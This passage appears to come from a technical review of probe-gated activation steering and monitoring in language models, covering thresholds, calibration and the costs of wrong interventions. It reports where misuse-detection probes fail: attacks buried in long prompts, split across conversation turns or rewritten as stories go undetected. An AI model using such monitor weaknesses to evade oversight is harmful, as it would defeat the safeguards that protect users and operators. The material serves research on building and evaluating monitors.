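A threshold can also fail when the requests change but the model does not. In Gao's test with planted instructions, the false-alarm rate on new tasks was almost twice the 10% limit. Adding information from the text to the monitor did not help, and the rate was 20%. More calibration data would have made the estimate for the old tasks more precise, but the new tasks would still have differed from them.

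In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind trained probes on Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They chose each probe's threshold using short prompts, counting a false alarm on an ordinary request as ten times as bad as a missed attack. They then applied the same threshold to other kinds of input, including prompts of up to about a million tokens that contained a short request alongside large amounts of computer code.

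| Probe | Harmless short prompts flagged (%) | Short attacks missed (%) | Harmless long prompts flagged (%) | Long attacks missed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, average over tokens | 1.05 | 13.7 | 0.5 | 99.1 |
| Attention, learned weighted average | 0.3 | 10.0 | 0.0 | 87.9 |
| Linear, highest moving average | 1.01 | 11.4 | 13.6 | 1.7 |
| MultiMax, sum of 20 maximum scores | 1.12 | 9.5 | 82.1 | 0.0 |
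| Attention, highest ten-token window | 0.7 | 8.6 | 1.2 | 3.0 |
| Attention, also trained on long prompts | 0.6 | 9.4 | 1.2 | 1.3 |

All six probes look usable on short prompts, but four of them fail badly on long ones, in opposite ways. Averaging the token scores can miss an attack in a long prompt because the other tokens dilute it. If 100 tokens score +10 and the rest score −1, the average is +0.1 in a prompt of 1,000 tokens but almost exactly −1 in a prompt of a million. Taking the maximum avoids this dilution, but a longer prompt has more tokens that could score high by chance and trigger a false alarm. The error rates alone don't show how much a separate threshold for long prompts would have helped.

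For their further experiments, Kramár and colleagues chose the probe that takes the highest score among ten-token windows. It does almost as well as the attention probe trained on long prompts, which took 22 times the resources to train. But it still missed 26% of attacks spread over several turns of a conversation and 42% of attacks that another model had rewritten as stories. Gemini 2.5 Flash itself, when prompted to classify the requests, missed 14% and 21% respectively.

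They also tried two thresholds. The probe decided requests that scored above the upper threshold or below the lower one, and passed the rest to Gemini 2.5 Flash. Passing on about 8% of requests gave a lower overall error than using either the probe or the language model alone, although the error bars were wide. The work informed the misuse probes that Google uses in public versions of Gemini. The main experiments covered only cyberattacks and monitored only what users sent, not what the model wrote.

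### Why a gate built for one model may not work on another

A threshold chosen for one model does not carry over to a different model, because the scores have a different scale. Sadeghi and Becker found that translating a probe between models can preserve much of its AUROC. The developer still needs a new threshold, however. A gate that acts when a model is likely to be wrong has a more basic problem, because the second model may contain less of the signal the gate relies on.

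Carmichael (2026), in *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers*, measured how much a model's activations help predict its errors beyond what its output confidence already predicts. Output confidence is the probability the model gives its top choice for the next token. It is available without a probe, so a gate gains little from a probe that only reproduces it. Carmichael trained linear probes to predict the model's loss, which is high when the model gave the actual next token a low probability. The score is the rank correlation between the probe's output and the loss, after controlling for confidence and the length of the activation vector.

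Across 14 models, controlling for confidence removed 60.3% of the probes' raw signal on average. The remainder differed even between models of the same size, at 0.263 in Qwen 2.5 3B and 0.091 in Llama 3.2 3B, and the results did not overlap for any of the seven random starting points used to train the probes. The smaller Llama 3.2 1B scored 0.286, so a result from one model may not hold for the next size up in the same family.

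These models differ in both design and training. To separate the two, Carmichael tested the Pythia models, which were trained on similar data with a common procedure. Three models with 24 layers and 16 attention heads scored about 0.10, while six with other designs scored between 0.21 and 0.38. One of the low-scoring models had reached 0.314 early in training and then lost most of the signal, even as its predictions improved. Design does not fully explain the scores, since Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B have the same number of layers and heads and the same activation size but scored 0.313 and 0.093.

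The practical difference is smaller than one would expect from these correlations. Carmichael flagged 20% of tokens with the probe and 20% with the confidence measure, then counted the errors (tokens with above-median loss) that only the probe caught. In GPT-2, these made up 14.9% of all errors, but a random score in place of the probe would have caught 13.0%. At a flag rate of 10%, the figures were 10.8% and 8.1%. On questions designed to elicit plausible falsehoods, the probes had an AUROC of only 0.50 to 0.57 in three models. A developer who wants a gate to catch confident factual errors should therefore check that a probe improves on confidence alone in the model they will use.

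## Intervening only when an internal signal calls for it

For a gate that uses a probe, the developer has to choose a threshold and decide how strongly to steer once the probe's score crosses it, as well as what to do on tasks where steering doesn't help. Some newer gates perturb the model slightly and measure its response instead of using a probe score.

### Switching steering on or scaling it

The simplest gate is a switch, which adds the full steering vector at each token whose score is above the threshold. A continuous gate scales the vector instead. Fereidouni, Sajjad and colleagues (2026), in *GAPS*, write both as

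h′ = h + a·g(h)·v,

where g(h) is either 0 or 1 for a switch and can take any value from 0 to 1 for a continuous gate. Their example of a switch is CAST, which steers when the activation is sufficiently aligned with a chosen direction. Their example of a continuous gate is DSAS, which uses a probe's output as g.

With a threshold of 0.5, a switch does nothing at a score of 0.49 and steers at full strength at 0.51, while a continuous gate steers at 49% and 51% of full strength. A continuous gate also steers harmless requests a little, but side effects grow with the square of steering strength, so a request with a score of 0.1 gets 10% of the steering and only about 1% of the side effects. But a real problem with a score of 0.5 gets only half the steering, which may be too weak to change the answer.

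Fereidouni and colleagues compared how well CAST and DSAS reduce toxic text at strengths that left general capabilities roughly unchanged. CAST lowered the share of toxic continuations from 6.5% to 3.7% in a Gemma model and from 6.4% to 3.6% in a Qwen model. DSAS lowered it to 3.5% in the Gemma model and 4.1% in the Qwen model, so DSAS did better on Gemma and CAST did better on Qwen.

GAPS adds a gate for each coordinate of the activation. It steers a coordinate only if that coordinate's values differ reliably between toxic and non-toxic examples and its current value is more typical of the toxic ones. In Gemma, adding GAPS to DSAS lowered toxicity from 3.5% to 0.5%. CAST and GAPS each lowered it to about 3% alone, and to 2.1% together. However, the vector that GAPS adds changes from token to token, so testing the full vector for side effects no longer tests the intervention actually applied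 to the model.

### Steering just enough to lower a predicted error

In *To Steer or Not to Steer?*, Hedström, Amoukou and colleagues (2025) use the probe to set the steering strength as well. Their method, Mechanistic Error Reduction with Abstention (MERA), tries to correct wrong answers on tasks with a fixed set of answers, such as deciding whether a text message is spam. "Abstention" here means leaving the model unsteered, not making it say "I don't know".

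They define the model's error as 1 minus the probability it gives to the correct answer. For each layer, they train a linear probe w to predict this error from the activation at the answer token, so the predicted error is w·h. Probes trained on SAE features did no better. Given a limit α on the predicted error, MERA looks for the smallest change v that meets it:

minimise ‖v‖² subject to w·(h + v) ≤ α.

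If w·h is already at or below α, the answer is v = 0. Otherwise, any movement perpendicular to w would make v longer without lowering the predicted error, so the shortest solution lies along w. Substituting v = c·w into w·(h + v) = α and solving for c gives

v = ((α − w·h) / ‖w‖²) · w.

For example, if w = (0.3, 0.4), the predicted error is 0.7 and the limit α is 0.4, then ‖w‖² is 0.25 and the solution is v = −1.2w = (−0.36, −0.48), which lowers the predicted error by 0.3, to the limit. With a predicted error of 0.5, v would be a third as long. α therefore determines both when to steer and how strongly. MERA applies the formula at every layer and token, which worked better in the group's tests than steering only the best layer.

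A probe's direction is often a poor one to steer along, so a developer can measure with the probe and steer along another direction u, such as the mean difference. A step of (α − w·h)/(w·u) along u still brings the predicted error, w·h, to α.

### Calibrating the threshold or leaving the model alone

Because a lower predicted error may not produce more correct answers, Hedström and colleagues choose α by testing it on N labelled questions that they did not use to train the probe:

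1. Measure the model's accuracy without steering, then with each of K candidate values of α.
2. Keep only the candidates that raise accuracy by more than ε + b, where b = √(ln(2K/δ) / (2N)).
3. Use the candidate with the largest gain. If none is left, do not steer on this task at all.

Here ε is the smallest gain worth having, δ is the accepted chance of a mistake, and b is a margin for chance variation, which grows with the number of candidates. With the paper's main settings (K = 10, N = 250, δ = 0.01 and ε = 0), b is 0.123. Steering therefore had to raise accuracy by more than 12.3 percentage points to be accepted, and the procedure would usually reject a real improvement of 5 points. Reducing the margin to 5 points would require about 1,520 questions.

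The intended guarantee is that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the chosen α improves average accuracy by more than ε. The proof assumes that calibration and future questions are drawn independently from the same distribution, and that the measured quantity lies between 0 and 1. But the change in accuracy on a single question can be −1, because steering can make a correct answer wrong. Allowing for this doubles the margin to 24.7 points, and the proof gives no guarantee for a margin of 12.3 points. The smaller margin probably still offers some protection, because steering leaves many answers unchanged, so the measured gain varies less than in the worst case.

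Even a valid guarantee would cover only average performance on one task, so some correct answers could still become wrong. Hedström and colleagues did not test whether MERA harms other abilities.

The tests covered six models with 1 to 3 billion weights, five tasks and two ways of extracting the answer. Accuracy rose in 24 of the 60 combinations, stayed the same in 34 and fell very slightly in two. A separate list of raw accuracy changes includes three losses of 1 to 4 points. The method can also make other directions safer to use. On yes-or-no questions with one LLaMA model, fixed steering along a mean-difference direction lowered accuracy by 2 points, while the calibrated version raised it by 35.

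Some of the largest gains are less impressive than they look. On the spam task, one Qwen model went from 10.8% to about 89% correct. Four of the six unsteered models scored exactly 10.8% with at least one way of extracting the answer, which suggests that they gave the rarer label every time. Always giving the other label would score 89.2%, so steering may have switched which label the model gave without making it better at recognising spam.

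### A gate for abstention

Sadeghi and Becker also added a gate to their steering towards "unknown", so that it would lose fewer correct answers. The gate allows steering only if the probe's score, taken before the model answers, is above the 90th percentile of scores for questions the model gets right. They decided in advance that the gate would pass if, compared with steering on every question, it kept at least 80% of the extra abstentions on uncertain errors and lost at most half as many correct answers.

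They also tried a gate that needs no probe. It uses the entropy of the first answer token, −Σ p(t) ln p(t), which is high when the model spreads its probability over many tokens.

| Model and gate | Extra abstentions kept (%) | Correct answers lost, relative to no gate (%) | Meets both limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA, probe | 65 | 33 | No |
| LLaMA, entropy | 90 | 46 | Yes |
| Qwen, probe | 84 | 29 | Yes |
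| Qwen, entropy | 76 | 43 | No |
| Gemma, probe | 95 | 80 | No |
| Gemma, entropy | 98 | 80 | No |

The Gemma result is weak evidence about either gate, because steering everything lost only five of 644 correct answers and each gate lost four. In LLaMA, the probe gate failed regardless of threshold, because every threshold low enough to keep 80% of the abstentions also lost more than half as many correct answers as steering everything did. In Qwen, the probe gate passed at thresholds from the 85th to the 95th percentile. The entropy gate needs almost no extra compute and did better in LLaMA, so any probe-based gate should have to beat it.

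Steering every question more gently can also reduce the number of correct answers lost, so Sadeghi and Becker compared the probe gate with ungated steering at the strength that lost the same share of correct answers. The gate raised abstention on uncertain errors more than ungated steering did in all three models (29 versus 25 percentage points in LLaMA, 25 versus 12 in Qwen and 17 versus 15 in Gemma). The difference is large only in Qwen, and the matched losses of correct answers in Qwen and Gemma amount to about four questions each.

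Gating also makes a KL budget on neutral text harder to interpret, because the divergence then depends on how often the gate opens on that text. In a separate experiment with a continuous gate, Sadeghi and Becker found that the gate for one truthfulness direction in LLaMA averaged 0.43 on the task and 0.21 on neutral sentences. A developer should therefore measure side effects on requests that open the gate.

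### Testing the response with a small push

A probe can indicate that an answer is likely to be wrong, but not whether an intervention would do anything about it. Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Adapter Representation Interventions via Energy Calibration*, test this with a trial push:

1. Run the prompt normally and store the activations from the intervention layer onwards.
2. Run it again with a small, learned change at that layer.
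3. At each layer, compute the distance between the two activations. The median of these distances is the "energy".
4. If the energy reaches a threshold, apply the full intervention. Otherwise, leave the model alone.

The full intervention consists of several small trained edits, and the method uses whichever one makes the model most confident in its answer. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on MMLU and on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions.

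| Model | TruthfulQA, unsteered | No gate | Gate | MMLU, unsteered | No gate | Gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 28.7 | 65.2 | 61.8 | 65.9 | 57.5 | 66.6 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 39.8 | 71.5 | 67.9 | 80.9 | 74.5 | 81.6 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 44.0 | 82.1 | 81.9 | 83.5 | 76.2 | 84.2 |

Without the gate, the intervention lowered MMLU scores by 6 to 8 points. The gate removed that loss and kept most of the gain on TruthfulQA. But energy measures only the size of the response, and a large response could be harmful. Yu and colleagues trained the trial push on the target tasks, so the gate may work partly by detecting the type of question. That would be enough to do well on two benchmarks this different.

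Yu and colleagues aim to reject 90% of the control inputs that need no intervention, but their formula sets the threshold at the 10th percentile of those inputs' energies, which would accept 90% of them. The stated aim requires the 90th percentile, so anyone who reimplements the method should check the threshold.

Nelwan and Wicaksono (2026), in *Deployable Per-Instance Multi-Layer Activation Steering for Large Language Models*, use short trial runs to decide how many layers to steer. Their system, W2S-Multi, answers yes-or-no questions in line with a persona. Given the prompt, one small model ranks the layers and another infers whether the persona's answer is "yes" or "no". A gate steers the top-ranked layer in a trial run and measures how much this raises the probability of the inferred answer. It adds layers one at a time until the next one contributes less than 0.1 percentage points,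 or until "yes" and "no" together lose so much probability that the output seems to be breaking down.

The gate steered 2.1 layers on average, instead of always steering three, and raised the probability of the persona's answer slightly more (by 8.9 points instead of 8.6). Severe losses of fluency fell from five to three in 2,400 test cases. In a simulation, a rule that also generated text at each step and checked its perplexity avoided all of them, but generating that text would make the gate much slower.

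### Predicting the outcome from the first few tokens

Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *When is Your LLM Steerable?*, asked how early a developer can tell whether a steering attempt will work. They steered three small models towards 150 concepts, from emojis to a lawyer persona, on 50 prompts and at many strengths. Another language model labelled each of the 1.4 million answers as too weak (the concept is missing), successful, or too strong (the answer is incoherent). Only 11 to 23% were successful, depending on the model and the type of steering vector. The strengths that worked varied widely between concepts and less between prompts.

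To predict the outcome, they let the steered model write six tokens and then ran the unsteered model on the same text, so that any difference in the activations came from the steering. They measured the size of this difference and how closely it aligned with the steering vector at four tokens and seven layers. A classifier made of decision trees then used these measurements to predict which of the three outcomes would occur.

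The table shows its macro-F1 for mean-difference vectors. This score combines precision and recall for each of the three outcomes, then averages the results. A perfect classifier scores 1. Each cell lists the scores for Qwen, Gemma and Llama, in that order.

| Information used | New prompts, familiar concepts | Unseen concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 0.80, 0.81, 0.80 | 0.70, 0.69, 0.72 |
| Size and direction of the activation differences | 0.76, 0.75, 0.74 | 0.72, 0.71, 0.72 |
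| Steering strength and vector length only | 0.70, 0.68, 0.78 | 0.56, 0.52, 0.64 |

For concepts the classifier has seen, the strength and the length of the vector predict much of the outcome, and in Llama they predict it almost as well as all the inputs together. The activations help most with concepts the classifier hasn't seen.

The classifier recognised 87 to 93% of the attempts that were too strong, but it labelled 20 to 37% of the successful ones as too weak. A controller that raised the strength after every "too weak" prediction would spoil some answers that would have succeeded. The classifier is better suited to stopping an attempt early than to strengthening one.

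Fan and colleagues sped up the search for a push strength that works. They ranked all the strengths by predicted success, generated full answers for at most 20 of them and stopped at the first one that worked. This found a working strength about 98% as often as trying every strength, and generated about 11% as many tokens. A simple search that starts with the weakest push and stops at the first success needed about 2.5 times as many tokens as their method. Both searches need a judge to check each full answer.

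### What a wrong gate or direction costs

Yu and colleagues measured how much accuracy falls when the gate opens on the wrong requests. They used GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, without recalibrating the threshold. At their loosest setting, which aimed to reject only half of the control inputs that need no intervention, accuracy fell from 77.4% to 74.5%. At a stricter setting, which aimed to reject 90% of them, accuracy did not fall, and the gain on TruthfulQA was only 1 point smaller than at the loosest setting.

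Gating had a larger downside in Sadeghi and Becker's LLaMA experiment. Compared with steering everything, the probe gate saved 42 correct answers but lost about 28 abstentions on uncertain errors. Counting only these two groups, the probe gate is worthwhile if a wrong answer is less than 1.5 times as bad as a lost correct one. The entropy gate saved 34 correct answers and lost about 8 abstentions, so it is worthwhile if a wrong answer is less than about 4 times as bad.

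Nelwan and Wicaksono measured the effect of inferring the wrong direction, which happened in 82 of their 2,400 test cases. A wrong inference makes the gate misidentify which layers are helping, but it doesn't reverse the push, because the steering vector is the same whichever answer the system infers. They compared the system with one that was always given the persona's answer. The system that had to infer the answer achieved at least 95% of the other's gain in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and persona, and 90% in the remaining one. In every combination, at most one answer per 100 changed from right to wrong. Wrong inferences could do more damage in a system that reversed its push according to the inferred direction.

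Occasional wrong inferences also did little harm because many answers are hard to change. The model strongly favoured the wrong answer on 206 inputs, and no method of choosing layers corrected 155 of them, not even an exhaustive search that used the correct answers. Steering the same layers on every input did much more harm. Steering five fixed layers, also chosen using the correct answers, turned 249 right answers wrong and corrected only 228.

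## How measurement errors become wrong interventions

A gated intervention uses separate measurements to find the steering direction, choose which answers to steer, and check the result. Each measurement can look accurate when tested alone, even if the intervention does more harm than good.

### A direction that is 60 degrees off

If a behaviour depends on movement along a direction u, and the developer steers along an estimate of u that is off by an angle θ, a push of strength a moves the activation a·cos θ along u and a·sin θ at right angles to it. At 60°, the activation moves half as far along u as intended. The developer may notice the weak effect and double the strength. This restores the intended movement along u, but it also doubles the off-target movement to 2a·sin 60°, about 1.73 times the intended movement.

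| Angle | Share of the push on target | Off-target part after compensating, relative to intended part | KL divergence after compensating, relative to a perfect direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20° | 0.94 | 0.36 | 1.1 |
| 40° | 0.77 | 0.84 | 1.7 |
| 60° | 0.50 | 1.73 | 4 |
| 80° | 0.17 | 5.67 | 33 |

The values in the last column are based on the square law for small pushes and the assumption that the model's predictions are equally sensitive to movement in every direction. Sensitivity varies by direction, so the actual effect on the predictions can be larger or smaller than the column shows.

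Too few examples can easily cause an error of this size. If a mean difference of true length D comes from n independent examples per class, in N dimensions with a within-class variance of τ each, then

cos²θ ≈ D² / (D² + 2Nτ/n).

With N = 4,000, τ = 1 and D = 10, the estimate is about 60 degrees off with 27 examples per class, 42 degrees off with 100 and 16 degrees off with 1,000. A developer can check for such errors without knowing the true direction by computing the mean difference on two separate sets of examples. If random noise puts each estimate 60 degrees off, the cosine between them is only about 0.25, because the two errors are nearly perpendicular. But if both sets share an accidental property, such as longer positive examples, the two estimates can agree and still be wrong.

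### New feature values with an old residual

In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) steered Claude 3 Sonnet by setting one SAE feature to a chosen value and leaving the residual (the part of the activation that the features do not explain) unchanged. This is reasonable at the layer of the edit, but the edit changes both the features and the residual at later layers. A researcher who predicts only the new feature values misses part of the effect.

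*Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (Li, 2026) measured how much this matters. An attribution graph uses gradients to estimate how changing one feature will affect the features at the next layer, so researchers can compare candidate features without testing each one. Most of the SAEs in the study keep a fixed number of the highest-scoring features at each token and set the rest to zero.

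With such a rule, a tiny change can swap one feature for another. Suppose feature A scores 1.01, feature B scores 0.99 and the cut-off lies between them. An intervention at the previous layer lowers A to 0.99 and raises B to 1.01. The activation hardly changes, but the sum of features loses 1.01 of A and gains 1.01 of B. If the two directions are perpendicular, the sum changes by a vector of length 1.43. The residual must change by almost the opposite amount, because the sum of features and the residual still add up to the activation. Writing the new feature values into the model with the old residual therefore introduces a large change that the original intervention did not cause.

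In 84% of cases, removing one feature at layer 3 of Pythia-70M changed which features the SAE at layer 4 selected. Li then tested how well predicted feature values at layer 4 reproduce the effect of such an intervention on the model's choice between verb forms such as "is" and "are". For each of 4,893 interventions that had a noticeable effect, Li wrote these values into layer 4 and kept the old residual.

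| Feature values written into layer 4 | Mean error in the predicted effect (logits) |
|---|---|
| Standard graph, same features stay selected | 0.146 |
| Standard graph plus randomly chosen new features | 0.185 |
| No change at all | 0.237 |
| Exact new values | 0.269 |
| Improved graph, selects features again | 0.285 |

Even using the exact feature values gave a larger error than assuming that the intervention had no effect. Using the exact values with the new residual eliminated the error, so the old residual caused the entire error of 0.269.

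The improved graph had predicted the feature values with a median relative error of 0.121, compared with 0.739 for the standard graph. A developer who chose between the graphs by this error would have picked the improved graph, which predicted behaviour worse. The test covered one pair of SAEs and one task. In another type of SAE, which has no fixed number of features, the features that switched on or off contributed very little to the change, so the problem may be much smaller there.

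A large residual can also be a reason not to steer. *Beyond Interpretability* (2025) uses SAE features to steer an image classifier and warns that edits that help on familiar images can do harm on images the SAE reconstructs poorly. It therefore doesn't steer the model when the SAE leaves too much of the variance unexplained, a check that needs no labels.

### How 24 corrections can cost 50 correct answers

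Suppose a model gives 10,000 answers, 100 of them wrong. A probe flags 80% of the wrong answers and 5% of the right ones. Steering the flagged answers corrects 30% of the wrong ones and makes 10% of the right ones wrong.

1. The probe flags 80 of the 100 wrong answers and 495 of the 9,900 right ones.
2. Steering fixes 24 of the 80 flagged errors.
3. Steering breaks about 50 of the 495 flagged correct answers.

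The model ends up with about 126 wrong answers instead of 100. If π is the share of answers that are wrong without steering, the intervention reduces the number of errors only if

π · 0.8 · 0.3 > (1 − π) · 0.05 · 0.1,

which gives π > 0.005/0.245, or about 2%.

Catching more errors would not alone change the result, because even a probe that caught all 100 would lead to only 30 corrections, fewer than the 50 losses. To break even, the developer would have to cut the false-positive rate to 2.4%, cut the breakage to 4.8% or raise the success rate of steering to 62%.

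The next table shows how errors in earlier measurements affect the result. For the weaker push, we assume that steering fixes the model's errors in proportion to movement along the true direction. For the doubled push, we assume that breakage grows with the square of the strength.

| Change to the example | Errors fixed | Correct answers broken | Error rate needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
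| None | 24 | 50 | 2.0% |
| Direction 60 degrees off | 12 | 50 | 4.0% |
| Direction 60 degrees off, push doubled | 24 | 198 | 7.7% |
| Threshold drift doubles the false-positive rate | 24 | 99 | 4.0% |

All of these figures give a broken answer the same weight as an uncorrected one. If an uncorrected error does more than about twice as much harm as a broken answer, the original intervention is worthwhile even at a 1% error rate.

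### Good detection with little correction

#### Missed medical hazards

In *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested whether interventions could correct a model that overlooks medical emergencies. They used 400 short cases, 144 of which described a hazard that needed action. Qwen 2.5 7B recognised 65 of the hazards, while a probe on its activations separated hazards from harmless cases with an AUROC of 0.982.

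They also tested Steerling-8B, a model that routes its computation through 33,732 labelled concepts whose values a user can set. Its results in the table cover only the physician-written cases.

| Intervention | Missed hazards corrected | Recognised hazards lost |
|---|---|---|
| Steerling, hazard concepts set to zero | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 |
| Steerling, random concepts set to zero | 26 of 85 | 29 of 47 |
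| Qwen, 20 SAE features | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 |
| Qwen, mean difference, strength 1 | 5 of 79 | 5 of 65 |
| Qwen, random direction, strength 1 | 7 of 79 | 7 of 65 |
| Qwen, mean difference, strength 10 | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 |

Only the strong push along the mean difference between recognised and missed hazards clearly corrected more cases than it broke. That direction had a cosine of 0.50 with the direction that separates hazards from harmless cases, so if a developer used one in place of the other, only half of the push would lie along the intended direction. The cosine does not show which of the two directions, if either, the model's answers depend on.

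The result at strength 10 is probably too favourable, because Basu and colleagues tested the direction on the same 144 hazards they had used to compute it. The counts also leave out the harmless cases, so a push that made the model call everything urgent would do well in this table. In the dataset, 6% of the real patient messages described a hazard. At that rate, a net gain of 15 in 144 hazards amounts to about six more correct answers per 1,000 messages, and seven additional false alarms per 1,000 would outnumber them.

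The study may also overstate how much information about hazards the model encoded. A physician wrote 132 of the 144 hazard cases, whereas 188 of the 256 harmless cases were real messages. A probe that detected only the source of the text would reach an AUROC of 0.83. The actual probe already reached 0.96 at the lowest layer, which suggests that wording alone could explain much of its performance.

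Surprisingly, the SAE edit changed nothing. Basu and colleagues suggest that later layers compensated for it, but a programming error that stopped the edit from taking effect would produce the same result. A test on a behaviour known to respond to steering can distinguish between these explanations.

#### Errors in medical exam questions

*Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (Liu, 2026) included such a test, and steering did change refusals. The main experiments concern medical exam questions that Llama-3.1-8B answers correctly in at least six of ten attempts but sometimes gets wrong after long reasoning. A probe distinguished these errors from other errors with 71.6% accuracy, only modestly better than the 66.7% from always choosing the larger group. Another probe distinguished them from correct answers with 81.5% accuracy.

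Liu tested 29 ways of steering a language model on 1,273 questions, and none reliably improved accuracy. Steering changed 38 to 56% of the answers in the conditions Liu examined closely, so it was not too weak to have an effect. Steering along the direction shared by different kinds of error lowered accuracy by 12.1 percentage points. Removing the direction for these particular errors corrected 131 answers but made 177 right answers wrong, while removing random directions had almost no effect on average.

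Liu's explanation is that the direction for these errors overlaps by about 88% with a general direction separating wrong answers from right ones, so pushing along it disturbs reasoning the model needs. Alternatively, the direction itself might be necessary for correct reasoning, and the data don't distinguish between these explanations. A small trained network that adjusted its edit to each activation did better, with 140 corrections and 104 losses.

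The probe was still useful without steering. Liu used a related probe to withhold the 40% of answers it rated least reliable, and accuracy on the rest was 5.5 points higher. Taking the majority answer from ten attempts raised accuracy by 7.4 points without withholding any answers, but required generating ten times as much text.

#### A critic that lowered task success

In *The Intervention Paradox* (Vasudev, Russak and colleagues, 2026), the detector is a critic, a small language model that reads an agent's steps as text and predicts whether the task will fail. The critic had an AUROC of 0.94 on tasks it had not seen in training. When it predicted failure, the system either undid the agent's last action and let it try again, or left the action in place and added a warning. The table shows the percentage of tasks completed without the critic and with the undo-and-retry method.

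| Agent's model | Research questions (HotPotQA) | General assistant tasks (GAIA) | Simulated household tasks (ALFWorld) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-8B | 57.0 → 54.7 | 18.9 → 12.2 | 5.8 → 6.9 |
| GLM-4.7 | 70.3 → 68.7 | 34.4 → 27.8 | 14.7 → 15.0 |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 64.0 → 38.5 | 46.7 → 16.7 | 16.1 → 15.8 |

The same critic did little damage to one agent and severe damage to another. Vasudev and colleagues explain this with two rates measured over all tasks. The first, r, is the share of failures that the intervention turns into successes, and the second, d, is the share of successes that it turns into failures. Intervening helps if the agent's failure rate exceeds d/(r + d). In the worked example, r is 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24 and d is 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.005, which again gives a threshold of 2%. In a trial on the household tasks, r was about 12% and d about 56%, so the threshold was 82%. The agent failed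 89% of the time, and intervening did help slightly.

Better prediction would not have helped much. On the research questions, Qwen completed 51% of tasks with the critic at its usual threshold and 49% when the system intervened equally often but at random. Even if the system had intervened only on tasks that would otherwise fail, the completion rate would have risen by just 4 to 8 percentage points, depending on the model. Nearly all the damage came from interventions in the first two steps, when the agent was often already on the right track.

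Vasudev and colleagues recommend estimating r and d by running about 50 tasks with and without the intervention. This trial is a small burden compared with a harmful release, but 50 tasks may be too few when one outcome is rare. If an agent completes 10.7% of its tasks, as in the household trial, the sample contains only about five successes that an intervention could turn into failures. Gao cites the critic's failure and treats whether an intervention helps and whether an alarm is valid as separate questions, because evidence for one does not establish the other.

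### Recovery in the middle of an answer

Steering can also lose its effect while the model is writing. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) asked five models to explain everyday subjects while steering them at every token towards unrelated ones. In one example, Llama-3.3-70B began an explanation of probability by discussing body positions, then wrote that it had made a mistake and started again, mostly on the right subject.

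The model restarted in 7.4% of its steered answers, and in 3.8% the last attempt was better than the first. The four smaller models restarted and improved in less than 1% of answers. Without steering, none of 7,892 answers contained a restart. These figures count only explicit restarts, so they exclude gradual returns to the subject.

The off-topic text itself seems to trigger most restarts. When McKenzie and colleagues gave the unsteered model the beginning of an off-topic answer, it restarted in 7 to 13.5% of cases, compared with 2 to 3% in matched cases under steering. With steering still on, they then scored the relevance of the model's continuations, which was 54.5 after a real restart, 30.4 after an on-topic passage of the same length and 8.7 with neither. Having relevant text to continue from therefore explains about half of the recovery. Setting 26 SAE features to zero reduced the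 number of restarts by a quarter, so these features also contribute to restarting.

If a recovery rate of 3.8% applied equally to successful corrections, the share of flagged errors fixed in the worked example would fall only from 30% to about 29%. But the rate depends on the prompt. Instructing the model to stop and return to the subject after going off topic raised the share of answers with a restart from 7.4% to 31.7%. A similar instruction in a developer's system prompt could unintentionally weaken a useful intervention. McKenzie and colleagues did not test steering for safety purposes, so it is unclear how often models would recover from it. A test that scores only the first sentences of each answer would miss the recovery.

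### When detection and correction fail on the same cases

An estimate of how many errors steering will fix has to use the success rate on the cases the probe flags, which can differ greatly from the average over all errors. Suppose there are 100 errors, and steering can fix 60% of one half and none of the other, for an average of 30%. If a probe catches 80 of the errors, steering fixes 18 when the 20 missed errors are all in the first half and 30 when they are all in the second, although the detection rate and the average success rate are the same.

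Correct answers can differ in the same way. Probes tend to score correct answers that the model gives with low confidence as errors, and these answers are also easy to change. The abstention gate that Sadeghi and Becker tested opened for about a tenth of the questions the model answered correctly. If the probe's score were unrelated to how easily steering breaks an answer, the gate would have lost about 10% as many correct answers as steering every question. In LLaMA, it lost 33% as many. A developer who finds that steering breaks 10% of all correct answers could therefore see it break about 30% of the flagged ones. In the worked example, steering would then break about 149 correct answers, and the break-even error rate would rise from 2% to 5.9%.

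A detector can also score highly by recognising difficult tasks, on which an intervention may be unable to prevent failure. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) therefore separates comparisons between different tasks from comparisons between successful and failed runs of the same task by the same model. Suppose an agent fails one task in 90% of runs and another in 10%. A detector that only identifies the task has an AUROC of 0.90 over all runs, but within each task it does no better than guessing.

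Raising the threshold helps only if steering works better on the answers where the probe is most confident. In Liu's experiments, the correlation between the probe's confidence and the effect of steering was −0.002, so a higher threshold would have reduced the number of answers steered without selecting the ones that steering could correct.

### Checking an intervention with the tool that chose it

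A developer who steers along a probe's direction and then checks the result with the same probe will always find that the intervention worked, even if that direction is wrong. If the probe's direction is 60 degrees away from the one the behaviour depends on, a push that raises the probe's reading by one unit moves the activation only half a unit along the right direction. The developer can detect this error only by measuring behaviour.

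Measuring behaviour does not help if the same faulty measure was used to define the errors. Basu and colleagues used a list of phrases such as "call your doctor" to decide whether the model had recognised a hazard. The list missed answers that gave the same advice in other words, such as telling staff to contact the patient's healthcare provider. With a refined list, the count of recognised hazards rose from 65 to 105, so about half of the 79 supposed errors may have been correct answers. They argue that this does not bias the comparison, because they scored both steered and unsteered answers with the original list. But that list also determined which cases went into the two groups used to derive the steering direction. If the misclassified cases had something in common, the direction would partly reflect wording, and an answer that merely switched to a listed phrase would count as a correction.

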